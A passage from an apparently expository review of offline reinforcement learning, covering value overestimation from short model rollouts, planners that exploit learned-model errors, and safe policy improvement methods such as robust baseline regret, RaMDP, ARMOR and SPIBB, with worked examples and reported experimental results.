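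They also looked for the same mechanism with learned models. On a Walker2d log, the estimated values exceeded 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, actual returns of that size would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step. The average reward in the simulated runs was only 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics, so false rewards in the model can't account for the inflated values. This check is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy over long plans, because short runs from logged states stay close to the data.

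RAVL avoids the explosion by training at least ten value functions and using the lowest estimate, which is also a form of pessimism, but about values instead of dynamics. Sims and colleagues argue that penalties for uncertain dynamics had been solving the edge-of-reach problem by accident, because the models disagree most far from the log. On three logs, the correlation between one such penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions was 0.27 to 0.49, so the two overlap only partly.

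These results are consistent with Theorem 3.1. With perfect dynamics, the model error is zero and every policy has the same return in the model as in the real environment. The whole loss is therefore planning error, which the theorem lists separately. The methods that failed had not found a policy close to the best one in their model.

The edge-of-reach explanation therefore covers methods that cut simulated runs short and fill in the rest with a learned value function. It doesn't explain why the planner picks the wrong fan setting in the two-state room, or the gridworld failures in a later section, because in both cases the planner solves the model exactly. The helicopter's planner didn't depend on learned values at the ends of short runs either, and Batch's results there varied with the data source. The declines in Kidambi and colleagues' tests are harder to classify. Their planner was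 a policy gradient, which can work from the rewards in simulated runs without the value update above, so exploitation of model errors remains the more natural explanation. Sims and colleagues treat errors in the dynamics as a separate problem, and they say edge-of-reach effects dominate on D4RL because the models learned there are highly accurate.

### Longer simulated runs

If short runs cause the problem, longer ones should help, provided that the model stays accurate enough. At γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 at the end of a run raises the estimate at the start by 53 if the run lasts 64 steps, but by only 0.6 if it lasts 512. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tests this idea with NEUBAY, an algorithm that has no penalty for uncertainty and routinely simulates runs of 64 to 512 steps. On 33 logs from two benchmark collections, it performed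 about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new best scores on seven. Versions with short runs failed because they severely overestimated values.

NEUBAY still has safeguards. It trains several models and ends a simulated run when their predictions disagree too much, so the policy doesn't train for long in regions where the models are unreliable. It also trains one policy to do well on average across the models, which gives the same kind of protection as the tokamak team's 25 networks. The policy has a memory, so it can adapt during deployment as its observations show which model is most accurate.

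A small example in the same paper shows why this can be better than pessimism. A machine has two arms, and the log contains only pulls of the first, which gives a reward half the time. A planner with a large enough penalty always pulls the first arm. Under NEUBAY's approach, the planner briefly tries the second arm during the 100 pulls of deployment, then settles on the better one. It loses a little if the second arm is worse but gains much more if that arm is clearly better. In the larger tests, NEUBAY also did best on low-quality logs and on medium-quality logs with moderate coverage. But the approach needs an environment where early mistakes do little harm, unlike the fork in the previous section.

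### The same model with a different optimiser

How much a planner exploits a model also depends on how it searches. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of planning with a neural network that predicts how images of a scene will change. The network learned from expert trajectories, which covered successful behaviour well and other behaviour poorly. One planner used gradients to repeatedly adjust a sequence of actions in the direction that most improved the predicted outcome. The other used the cross-entropy method, which samples many sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them.

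For each plan, the team measured the gap between the real final distance to the goal and the distance the model predicted. On 50 unseen maze trajectories, the gradient planner made the predicted distance small but didn't reduce the real one, so the gap grew as optimisation went on. The sampling planner had almost no gap. Both planners used the same model and data, so poor coverage alone can't explain the gradient planner's failure. The coverage ratio matters only for the plan the search selects, and the sampling planner didn't find the model's damaging errors.

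Agrawal and colleagues then tried two ways of retraining the model. One was a version of DAgger, in which they ran the gradient planner's actions in the true simulator and added the results to the training data. It didn't improve gradient planning. This is consistent with the helicopter results, because Theorem 4.1 still includes the planning error, and new data don't necessarily make the optimisation easier. After this retraining, the predicted outcome as a function of the actions was still almost as rough as before, with poor solutions where a gradient method can get stuck.

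The other remedy needs no new data. It slightly changes the logged states and actions in the ways that most increase the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original next state anyway. With this training, gradient planning matched or beat the sampling planner on six simulated tasks and a benchmark of real human movement, in about a tenth of the time. The training makes the model smoother, which helps the search, but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate outside the logged data, because a changed action would really lead to a slightly different next state.

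All the planning results used frequent replanning, which is a safeguard too. The planner carried out only the first part of each plan, observed the real state and planned again. This stops prediction errors from accumulating over a whole task, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

### Removing part of the data on purpose

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, varied the coverage of the data. They built 23 datasets without rewards for two simple navigation environments and compared five model-free methods with PLDM, a planner with no explicit penalty for uncertainty. PLDM learns a compact representation of each image and predicts how actions change it. Given an image of the goal, it searches for actions that bring the predicted representation close to the goal's.

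In the first environment, a dot has to reach a goal in another room through a single door. The first dataset had three million transitions, and about 35% of its trajectories passed through the door. Trained on this dataset, PLDM succeeded in 79.6% of trials and the five model-free methods in 86 to 100%. In a second dataset of the same size, no trajectory crossed the door. With this dataset, PLDM's success rate fell to 34.4%, and four of the model-free methods fell to between 8 and 26%. The fifth, HILP, which learns a representation in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, stayed at 100%.

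Any policy that goes through the door has an infinite coverage ratio on the second dataset, so Theorem 3.1 gives no guarantee for it. PLDM still crossed about a third of the time, presumably because moving through a doorway resembles moving across open floor. HILP's perfect score shows that the task was possible without crossings in the data. Most of PLDM's failures therefore came from its method, and the bounds on unavoidable loss don't account for them.

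PLDM also performed well on other kinds of poor data. It was the most successful method when data were scarce, with a success rate of nearly 50% from only a few thousand transitions. It also held up better than most methods when the logged movements were random. A random walk is a bad example of how to reach a distant goal, but it shows what each small movement does, which is all a dynamics model needs to learn.

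Several features of the set-up protected the planner. It replanned after every step in the two rooms and after every four steps in the mazes described below. Its predictor was trained over 16 steps at a time. In the two-room environment, no action could move the dot more than 2.45 pixels, and the logs contained steps of every size up to that limit in every direction. Every kind of movement the planner could choose was therefore in the logs, even when it chose a place that was not, such as the doorway. A controller with many settings that its operators never use would lack this last protection.

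In the second environment, Sobal and colleagues trained each method on a million random transitions from as few as five mazes, then tested it on mazes whose wall layouts were not in the data. PLDM was the only method that reliably succeeded. All six methods had scored at least 97% when trained and tested on a single maze, so the difference came from generalising to new walls. The laws of motion were the same in every maze, and a model that had learned them locally could use them to plan new routes. The team cautions that these are simple navigation problems and that the results may not carry over to physical robots. Planning took 13.4 seconds per two-room episode, about 100 times as long as the 0.12 seconds a model-free policy took.

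## Guaranteeing improvement over a baseline for every plausible model

Safe policy improvement is a precise form of the aim of not falling below the policy already in use. For a tolerance ζ of at least zero and a failure probability δ, a method must satisfy

Pr( J(π̂) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the new policy may fall more than 0.1 below the baseline in at most 5% of cases. This probability is usually over the random draw of the log. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) states a Bayesian version, in which the log is fixed and the probability is over the environments that could have produced it. A method that always returns the baseline meets both requirements, so a useful method must also find improvements.

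### Testing a policy before accepting it

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an early method that does not fit a model. The user chooses δ and a minimum acceptable return. Setting this minimum to J(π_b) − ζ matches the definition above. The method then works as follows.

1. Set aside a fifth of the logged episodes for choosing a policy and keep the rest for testing it.
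2. Use the first part to find one candidate that seems likely to perform well and pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Accept the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise, keep the baseline.

The split prevents the same lucky records from influencing both the choice of a policy and its test. If a search tests two policies on the same data, the chance of wrongly accepting one can be as high as 2δ, and a real search considers far more than two. Repeating the whole procedure also adds risk. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's upper bound on the probability of failure over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. Ten rounds at 5% each could therefore have a 50% chance of at least one failure.

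The lower bound comes from importance sampling, which reweights logged episodes to show how a different policy would have done. Each episode's return is multiplied by

w = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t)

so episodes that the new policy would produce more often count for more. The average of the weighted returns is right in expectation if the baseline sometimes takes every action that the new policy takes. The calculation needs the baseline's action probabilities but no model, and it works even if the recorded state leaves out something relevant.

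Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of turning the weighted returns into a lower bound. The first makes no further assumptions. The other two, a t-test and a bootstrap, give tighter bounds but rely on approximations that could push the error rate above δ. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the first bound allowed an improvement with 900 episodes, or 400 when cross-validation restricted the search. In a version that kept collecting data, the method wrongly accepted policies less than 0.6% of the time, below the permitted 5%. However, they set the minimum acceptable return to an estimate of the baseline's return, so any error in that estimate would carry over to the comparison.

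### Why long episodes weaken the test

The weight is a product with one factor per step, so it can become very large. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) gives an example. An episode has T steps with two actions at each, and it earns a reward of 1 only if the policy chooses the first action every time. The baseline chooses at random and the new policy always chooses the first action, so the new policy's true return is 1.

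A logged episode matches the new policy with probability 1/2^T. A matching episode has weight 2^T, and all others have weight zero. The average weight over n episodes has variance (2^T − 1)/n. With 20 steps and 1,000 episodes, the standard deviation is about 32, though the true value is 1. The estimate would be zero in 99.9% of such logs and about 1,049 or more in the rest.

A common fix is to divide by the total weight instead of the number of episodes. In this example, the estimate is then zero until a matching episode appears and exactly right afterwards, but a match still takes on the order of 2^T episodes. Another fix is to weight each reward only by the actions taken up to that point, which makes no difference here because the only reward comes at the end. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) show in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance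 Sampling* that this second fix does not always reduce the variance in finite episodes, and give conditions under which it does.

With the assumption-free bound, the test usually errs by rejecting good policies rather than accepting bad ones. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) found that a bound of this kind stayed near zero in its comparison, and notes that a tight bound could require ten million episodes. The problem is milder when the new policy resembles the baseline, because the factor is 1 wherever the two agree. If two 20-step policies like those above differ at only three steps, the largest weight is 8.

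Even a precise test can only accept or reject a new policy as a whole. An operator might prefer to use the new policy where the data support it and the baseline elsewhere. Petrik and colleagues set out to do this with a learned model.

### The set of plausible models

Their uncertainty set U contains every model M whose predictions stay within a known distance of the fitted model's:

‖M(·|s,a) − P̂(·|s,a)‖₁ ≤ e(s,a) for every state s and action a

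For a table of counts, they set

e(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) · ln( |S||A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

and then U contains the true dynamics P with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor 2^|S| makes the limit loose in large problems. With 1,000 states, four actions and 95% confidence, a state-action pair needs more than 350 records before the formula rules out anything.

A robust Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the dynamics could be any model in such a set, and the planner values each policy by its return in the worst one. The set limits each state-action pair separately, so a program can find the worst case one pair at a time:

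V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ min_M Σ_s′ M(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The inner minimum is easy to calculate by moving up to e(s,a)/2 of the probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that this pair-by-pair structure makes classical methods such as robust value iteration possible.

In the two-state room, the limits found earlier put the worst plausible chance of cooling at about 0.63 on high and zero on low.

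| Fan setting when warm | Return in the fitted model | Real return | Worst plausible return | Best plausible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7.49 | 7.49 | 6.45 | 8.33 |
| Low | 8.26 | 5.87 | 0 | 8.65 |

Planning for the worst case selects high and avoids the loss of 1.62.

### Comparing both policies in the same model

Suppose the baseline is to run the fan on high whenever the room is warm. A simple safety test would accept a new policy only if its worst plausible return is above the baseline's best. The baseline fails this test against itself, because its worst plausible return is 6.45 and its best is 8.33. The test evaluates the new policy as if the room cools badly and the baseline as if it cools well, although both would run in the same room.

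Petrik and colleagues therefore value both policies in the same model and maximise the worst-case difference:

π_S = argmax_π min_{M∈U} [ J_M(π) − J_M(π_b) ]

They call this minimising robust baseline regret. In their example, the baseline earns 0 at the first step and an alternative earns 1. Both policies then reach the same state, which adds either 10 or −10 to the return, and the data do not show which.

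| | If the state adds 10 | If the state adds −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Under separate tests, the operator keeps the baseline because the alternative's worst case of −9 is below the baseline's best case of +10. The alternative nevertheless has a guaranteed gain of 1 under the joint test. Even if the first reward were 19 instead of 1, the operator would still keep the baseline under the separate tests, since the alternative's worst case would be only 9. Any policy that passes the separate tests also passes the joint one, because the worst-case difference between the policy and the baseline is never smaller than the policy's worst case minus the baseline's best case.

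The objective also differs from worst-case regret, which compares a policy with the best policy for each model, as in the earlier table of losses for the room. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that the objective here uses the same baseline policy for every model.

### When only a random choice guarantees a gain

The best policy for the joint objective may have to randomise, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that does not. Petrik and colleagues show this in their Example 4, which has no discounting. At the first state, action a₂ ends the episode with a reward of 2. Action a₁ either leads to a second state or ends the episode with a reward of 1, and both outcomes are plausible. At the second state, the policy can choose a reward of 2 or 3. The baseline takes a₁ and, if it reaches the second state, takes the reward of 2.

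| Policy | Return if a₁ leads to the second state | Return if a₁ ends the episode | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| a₁, then the reward of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a₁ or a₂ with equal probability, taking 3 if offered | 2.5 | 1.5 | ½ |

Each pure choice improves on the baseline in one model and equals it in the other. Choosing each with probability ½ gains ½ in both models. No other mixture guarantees more, since choosing a₁ with probability p gains p in one model and 1 − p in the other.

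The team concludes from this example that restricting the search to deterministic policies can reduce the gain by an unlimited factor, because the best deterministic gain is zero. A conference reviewer of Petrik and colleagues' paper asked why they measured the reduction as a ratio. In absolute terms, the reduction here is only ½.

### Safety and the remaining loss

The proof of safety is short. The baseline is one of the policies the planner may choose, and its difference from itself is zero in every model. The largest worst-case difference is therefore at least zero. If U contains P, the real difference can't be smaller than the worst case, so

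J(π_S) − J(π_b) ≥ min_{M∈U} [ J_M(π_S) − J_M(π_b) ] ≥ 0

With probability at least 1 − δ, this meets the definition of safe policy improvement with tolerance ζ = 0. The proof holds even when coverage is poor, because the planner can still keep the baseline when little data makes the set of plausible models large. The proof requires an exact solution, or at least one whose worst-case difference is known to be nonnegative.

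Theorem 5 limits how far π_S can fall short of the best policy. Start by writing the sub-optimality as the baseline's shortfall minus the improvement:

J(π⋆) − J(π_S) = [J(π⋆) − J(π_b)] − [J(π_S) − J(π_b)]

The real improvement is at least π_S's worst-case improvement. That in turn is at least π⋆'s worst-case improvement, because π_S has the highest worst-case improvement of any policy. If M is the model in which π⋆ compares worst with the baseline, then

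J(π⋆) − J(π_S) ≤ [J(π⋆) − J_M(π⋆)] + [J_M(π_b) − J(π_b)]

Each bracket is the error in one model's estimate of one policy's return, so the simulation lemma applies. Both M and P lie within e of the fitted model and can be up to 2e apart, which cancels the lemma's factor of ½. Since π_S is also no worse than the baseline, the result is

J(π⋆) − J(π_S) ≤ min{ H ( Σ d_π⋆ e + Σ d_πb e ), J(π⋆) − J(π_b) }

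The theorem's bound does not include the learned policy's occupancy. Ross and Bagnell had to collect new data to remove c(π̂) from their bound, whereas here the choice of objective removes it. The bound is useful when the log covers the best policy and the baseline well, even if it covers every other policy poorly, but the team's bound for planning without safeguards depends on the largest error anywhere.

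The earlier two-action example shows how the theorem works. Suppose the baseline always takes the logged action, a, which has enough records to make its error negligible. If the unlogged action, b, leads to zero reward, the best policy is a, both error sums are near zero, and the theorem's bound on the loss is close to zero. Planning without safeguards lost 4.5 in the same case. If b instead leads to a reward of 1 forever, the best policy takes b, whose error could be 2. The first term in the minimum is then at least 18, so the bound is the second term, the baseline's shortfall of 4.5. The joint objective keeps a in this case and loses exactly 4.5.

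### Why the exact problem is hard

Finding the worst model for a single policy is easy because a low value in one state never conflicts with low values elsewhere. To minimize the difference between the new policy's return and the baseline's, the same model has to make the first low and the second high. Where both policies take the same action, a change in the model can lower or raise both returns. The net effect on the difference depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the model's probabilities everywhere else, so the worst model can no longer be found one state-action pair at a time.

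Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. They start from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to its variables makes a logical formula true. They build a decision problem in which each plausible model represents one such assignment. The new policy gets its minimum return of −1 and the baseline gets its maximum of +1 in the same model only if that model's assignment makes the formula true. An algorithm that could find the worst-case difference between the two returns could therefore decide satisfiability, so even checking one given policy is NP-hard.

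One reviewer pointed out that the result depends on how the uncertainty set is described. If all the models were listed, checking each in turn would take time proportional to the length of the list. The problem is hard because a short description, with one error limit per state-action pair, can represent exponentially many combinations.

The problem can have a simple exact solution when there is only one decision to make. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) studies a choice between two treatments when hidden factors may have influenced the logged decisions. The policy with the best worst-case improvement keeps the baseline's decision whenever the plausible range for the treatment's effect includes zero.

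Sequential problems are also easy when the model has no error at any action the baseline takes, because the baseline's return is then the same in every plausible model. Subtracting this constant return does not change which policy is best, so the problem becomes an ordinary robust Markov decision process, solvable in polynomial time.

### Three algorithms that run in polynomial time

Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm creates this easy case artificially by setting e(s,a) to zero wherever a is the baseline's action. It leaves the other limits unchanged and solves the resulting robust problem. They give two reasons for setting these limits to zero. First, the baseline often produced the log, so its actions should be well recorded. Second, errors in the baseline's transitions often affect both policies in the same way, as in the example with +10 and −10, where the algorithm finds the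 guaranteed gain.

But the safety proof no longer applies, because the reduced set may not contain the true dynamics. If the data include only a few records of the baseline's action in a rarely visited state, and those happened to turn out badly, the algorithm treats the resulting low estimate as exact and may switch to a worse action.

Laroche and colleagues left this algorithm out of their comparisons for three reasons. First, they consider the assumption of no error very restrictive, and if the baseline takes every action with some probability, the algorithm becomes planning without safeguards. Second, they say it needs so much computation that its safety is hard to check by experiment except on simple tasks. Third, it needs a conservative acceptance test to keep a guarantee, and that test consistently failed in their experiments.

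The two-state room shows that the first objection is serious. Its old controller chose low in two of 102 warm steps. If the baseline policy uses those frequencies, the algorithm sets every error limit to zero, treats the two lucky records as exact and selects low. The real return falls from 7.48 to 5.87. Petrik and colleagues define their problem for a deterministic baseline, which avoids this failure, but many logs come from policies that randomise.

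The second algorithm keeps the full uncertainty set. It finds the policy with the best worst-case return and accepts it only if that return is above the baseline's best plausible return. Otherwise, it keeps the baseline. The algorithm is safe whenever U contains P, and its loss has the same limit as in Theorem 5. Despite the equal limits, the two algorithms differ greatly in practice, because this one uses the separate tests that reject the guaranteed gain in the +10 and −10 example.

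The third, Petrik and colleagues' reward-adjusted method (RaMDP), needs only ordinary planning. It keeps the fitted dynamics and subtracts a penalty from each reward. If R is the reward range, the new reward is

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − γR/(2(1−γ)) · e(s,a)

The penalty is the simulation lemma's bound on the loss from an error of e at one step. The method subtracts it from the reward at every visit, so a policy's penalised return is never higher than its worst plausible return. The method has the same acceptance test and the same bound on its loss as the robust algorithm.

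The penalty is often far too large, because few errors reduce the return by the full difference between the best and worst conceivable states. In the room, it subtracts 0.60 from each cool step and 1.79 from each warm step on high. The penalised return of always choosing high is −0.96, compared with a worst plausible return of 6.45 and a real return of 7.49. The method still ranks high above low, but no policy could pass the acceptance test. The acceptance tests for both the robust algorithm and RaMDP also failed every time in Laroche and colleagues' experiments.

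### Grid and energy-trading experiments

Petrik and colleagues first compared the methods on a simulation of customers using a website. The simulation is a grid with 12 columns for the stage of the visit, three rows for conditions such as satisfaction, and four actions that sometimes fail. The baseline was the best policy that ignores the rows. They built models from up to about 3,000 transitions collected by a random policy and averaged the results over 40 runs.

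Planning without safeguards could do much worse than the baseline, especially with few samples. The approximate algorithm reliably outperformed the baseline, and by a substantial margin even when the model error was large. RaMDP was extremely conservative. With 144 state-action pairs, 3,000 transitions average about 21 per pair. At that sample size, the formula gives an error limit of about 1.8 at 95% confidence, when the maximum possible error is 2. Such loose limits probably explain much of the gap between the approximate algorithm and the methods that kept all the limits.

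These results are encouraging for the approximation because one of its justifications didn't apply. The data came from random actions, so it covered the baseline's actions no better than the others. But the test is small and shows only that the algorithm was safe in this environment.

The second experiment was energy trading with a battery. At each step, the policy chooses how much energy to buy or sell based on the battery's charge and capacity and the current price. Battery physics is well understood, so only the price's movement among ten levels was uncertain, rather than the transitions for all 1,000 state-action pairs. The baseline policy came from a simplified version of the problem with three price levels. High prices were rare in the data, so the model's estimates were much less certain for some states than for others.

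Averaged over five runs, the approximate algorithm did best in most cases. Robust planning without a baseline did about as well as planning without safeguards. The evidence is weaker than in the grid experiment. If the axis label on the published chart is correct, the differences were only fractions of a percent. A reviewer also questioned the assumption that the baseline's transitions are known, since trading decisions do not control the price. The algorithm treats the same price movements as certain after the baseline's action and uncertain after any other. This favours the baseline's action for no physical reason, which may have helped in states with little data.

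### A later method for the joint objective

Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same objective to problems too large for tables. The uncertainty set in their method, ARMOR, contains every model in a chosen class that fits the log nearly as well as the best-fitting one. The same safety proof applies, and the baseline doesn't have to be the policy that produced the log. They also prove that, with a suitable uncertainty set, the shortfall against any comparison policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. The size of the shortfall also depends on how well the log covers that policy and the baseline.

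Their example has five cells in a row, and the process starts in the middle. The log contains only moves to the left, which end at a reward of 0.1. The baseline always goes right, where the real reward is 1, but the log contains no record of it. A method that avoids unrecorded actions would go left. Under the joint objective, going left is risky because in some plausible models the baseline earns much more. Copying the baseline is the only way to avoid doing worse than it in those models, so the planner goes right.

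ARMOR solves the NP-hard problem only approximately. It trains a neural-network model and value functions to make the new policy look as bad as possible relative to the baseline, with a penalty for fitting the log poorly. At the same time, it adjusts the policy more slowly to improve its estimated performance relative to the baseline. The guarantee fails if this training stops far from the true worst case, a limitation that Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge.

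ARMOR was tested on 14 logs from simulated robots, with baselines that imitated experts and took actions missing from the logs. The new policy was clearly better than the baseline on five logs and no worse on the other nine. "No worse" meant that the confidence intervals overlapped, which could hide a small decline. Near-expert baselines also left little room for improvement.

The same paper shows that the joint objective can never guarantee an improvement over a baseline that is optimal in at least one plausible model, because no policy beats the baseline in that model. One such baseline is the policy found by planning in the fitted model without safeguards. If the operator of the two-state room were already running the fan on low, the joint objective could not guarantee any gain and could leave the fan on low, even though switching to high would raise the real return by 1.62.

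## Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

Finding the policy with the best worst-case gain over the baseline is NP-hard because the planner has to search for the worst model. Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), avoids that search by limiting which policies the planner may choose. It optimises the policy in the fitted model but copies the baseline wherever the log has too few records.

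Formally, Laroche and colleagues want the policy with the highest return in the fitted model, subject to a limit on the damage in any plausible model:

max_π Ĵ(π), subject to J_M(π) ≥ J_M(π_b) − ζ for every M in U

SPIBB solves this only approximately, because it searches only policies whose possible shortfall it can bound. It may therefore miss a better policy that also meets the condition.

### The update in one state

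The method works as follows.

1. Count the records N(s,a) of each state-action pair and fit the model.
2. Choose a threshold N∧ and mark every pair with fewer than N∧ records.
3. Give each marked action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
4. In each state, add up the baseline's probabilities for the unmarked actions. Give the whole sum to the unmarked action with the highest value in the model.
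5. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

An action's value is the return in the model from taking it once and then following the current policy. The table takes its values and probabilities from an example by Laroche and colleagues. The record counts are invented to match 100 visits to the state, and the threshold is 25 records.

| Action | Records | Value in the model | Baseline probability | Marked? | New probability |
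|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.1 |
| a₂ | 40 | 2 | 0.4 | No | 0 |
| a₃ | 30 | 3 | 0.3 | No | 0.7 |
| a₄ | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.2 |

The two unmarked actions have a combined probability of 0.7, and SPIBB assigns all of it to a₃. This raises the average value in the model from 2.6 to 3.0. Planning without safeguards would always take a₄ and predict a value of 4. SPIBB ignores both the high estimate for a₄ and the low estimate for a₁ because they are based on too few records.

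In the two-state room, with a threshold of 10, SPIBB marks the action low in the warm state as having too little data, because it has only two records. SPIBB keeps the probability of low at 2% and gives the other 98% to high, so it returns the baseline again. With a threshold of 2 or less, it would rely on the two lucky records and switch to low, as Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm did.

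The restriction adds almost no computing time to ordinary planning. Laroche and colleagues also prove that the repeated updates converge to the allowed policy with the highest return in the fitted model.

When the baseline produced the log, SPIBB can improve on it only if the baseline varies its actions. A deterministic baseline takes a single action in each state, so SPIBB marks all the others as having too little data, keeps their probabilities at zero and returns the baseline, however long the log is. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* with a controller they designed by hand for one test. They made it act at random 10% of the time so that the log would contain more than one action per state.

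### Why copying the baseline is safe

Petrik and colleagues' bound for planning without safeguards depends on the largest error anywhere, and so on the pair with the fewest records. In all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, that error limit would have been 2, which makes the bound useless. Their Theorem 2 replaces the smallest count in the log with the threshold N∧, which the user chooses. With probability at least 1 − δ,

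J(π̂) − J(π_b) ≥ [Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π_b)] − 4εV_max/(1−γ)

ε = √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

Here V_max is an upper limit on the size of any return. (The paper's main text misprints the formula with the logarithm outside the square root, but the appendix has it inside.) The bracket is the improvement the model predicts. It is never negative, because the baseline is one of the allowed policies and π̂ is the best of them in the model. The tolerance ζ is the last term minus this improvement.

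The bound doesn't contain the errors at marked pairs, even though the new policy still takes marked actions. Suppose, for example, that an unmarked action has 200 records, and ten of them lead to a state that appears nowhere else in the log. If the threshold is above 10, every action in that state is marked, and the model may be badly wrong about each one. But the new policy behaves there exactly as the baseline did, so the 200 records already show what follows the unmarked action, including what happens after reaching that state. If the new policy takes the unmarked action more often, it reaches the state more often, but the log already shows what proportion of the time the action leads there.

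The proof turns this into a new decision problem, where each choice is an unmarked action together with everything that follows until the policy next picks an unmarked action. In between, the policy takes only marked actions, with the baseline's probabilities. Each choice starts from a pair with at least N∧ records, so its outcome has an error of at most ε. An argument like the simulation lemma then shows that the model's estimate of any allowed policy's return is off by at most 2εV_max/(1−γ). Applying this bound to both the new policy and the baseline gives the 4 in the theorem.

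This argument holds only if the baseline produced the log, because otherwise the records would not show how the baseline continues after an unmarked action. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the limit for each policy could be half as large, but they have not proved it. If they are right, a quarter of the records would be enough for the same guarantee.

If V_max is fixed, the last term grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ). But when the agent can receive rewards at every step, V_max also grows with 1/(1−γ), so the term grows with 1/(1−γ)², as in the simulation lemma.

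### Choosing the threshold

When the threshold is zero, SPIBB marks no state-action pairs, so it plans without safeguards. If the threshold is infinite, it marks every pair and returns the baseline. Between these extremes, quadrupling the threshold halves the last term of the theorem but leaves the planner fewer actions to improve. The table shows this effect in the four-action state, with the values held fixed.

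| Threshold N∧ | Marked actions | New policy | Average value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | None | Always a₄ | 4.0 |
| 11 to 20 | a₁ | a₁ 10%, a₄ 90% | 3.7 |
| 21 to 30 | a₁, a₄ | a₁ 10%, a₃ 70%, a₄ 20% | 3.0 |
| 31 to 40 | a₁, a₃, a₄ | The baseline | 2.6 |
| Above 40 | All | The baseline | 2.6 |

At a threshold of 31, a₂ is still unmarked, but there is no other unmarked action to shift probability to or from. The main results in the experiments below used thresholds of about 1 to 20, which the next section shows are far too low for Theorem 2 to give a useful guarantee. These results are therefore evidence of how the method behaves in practice, separate from the proof.

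### A variant that may only lower marked actions

Laroche and colleagues also tested a one-sided version, in which a marked action may have less than its baseline probability but never more. In the four-action state, this version drops a₁ because its estimated value is low. It keeps the probability of a₄ at 0.2 and gives a₃ the remaining 0.8, which raises the average value in the model to 3.2.

The convergence proof still holds for the one-sided version, but the safety proof does not. Suppose the ten records of a₁ by chance understate its real value, which is 10, while the other estimates are right. The baseline then really earns 3.5 on average. The original version keeps a₁ and earns 3.9, but the one-sided version earns 3.2, which is worse than the baseline.

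The one-sided version nevertheless did better in most of the tests, in both safety and average return. A reasonable baseline tends to choose good actions more often than bad ones, so an action with few records is more likely to be bad. Dropping it when its estimate is also low is usually right, provided the baseline is better than chance and the log came from it.

### Results on a small grid

The first test was a 5×5 grid where the agent could move up, down, left or right. A move went in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. The agent started in one corner, and the goal was in the opposite corner. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, with γ = 0.95. The baseline had a return of 0.4, roughly equivalent to reaching the goal in 18 steps, and the best policy had a return of 0.6, roughly equivalent to 10 steps.

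Laroche and colleagues repeated the procedure 100,000 times for each log size, from 10 to 10,000 episodes. Each time, they generated a new log, trained a policy with each method and measured its real return. They reported the mean return over all runs and over the worst 1%. The worst-case mean matters more for safety because an operator has only one log and cannot average over others.

Planning without safeguards beat the baseline on average but fell well short of the best policy, and its results did not improve steadily with more data. Its worst 1% of runs were very bad, sometimes even with very large logs. As in the two-state room, the planner relied on a few lucky records. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large log contained them only once or twice.

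The way the planner treated missing actions probably explains why more data didn't steadily help. Laroche and colleagues gave state-action pairs with no records the lowest possible value, so the planner avoided them. A pair became dangerous only when it got its first few records. If a log contains 0.1 records of a pair on average, the chance that it contains one or two is about 10%. That chance rises to 55% with ten times as much data, before falling to 0.3% with a hundred times as much. A log long enough to solve this problem for one pair may therefore create it for a rarer one.

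The other methods had different weaknesses:

- **Importance sampling.** The acceptance test by Thomas and colleagues was nearly safe. It was cautious with small logs and slightly better than unprotected planning with large ones. Its best setting, however, required a confidence of only 10%.
- **Robust planning.** Without its acceptance test, which always failed, this method did worse than unprotected planning. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and ignored the goal.
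- **RaMDP.** Petrik and colleagues' reward penalty matched the best methods on average, but its worst runs fell below the baseline when logs were small.

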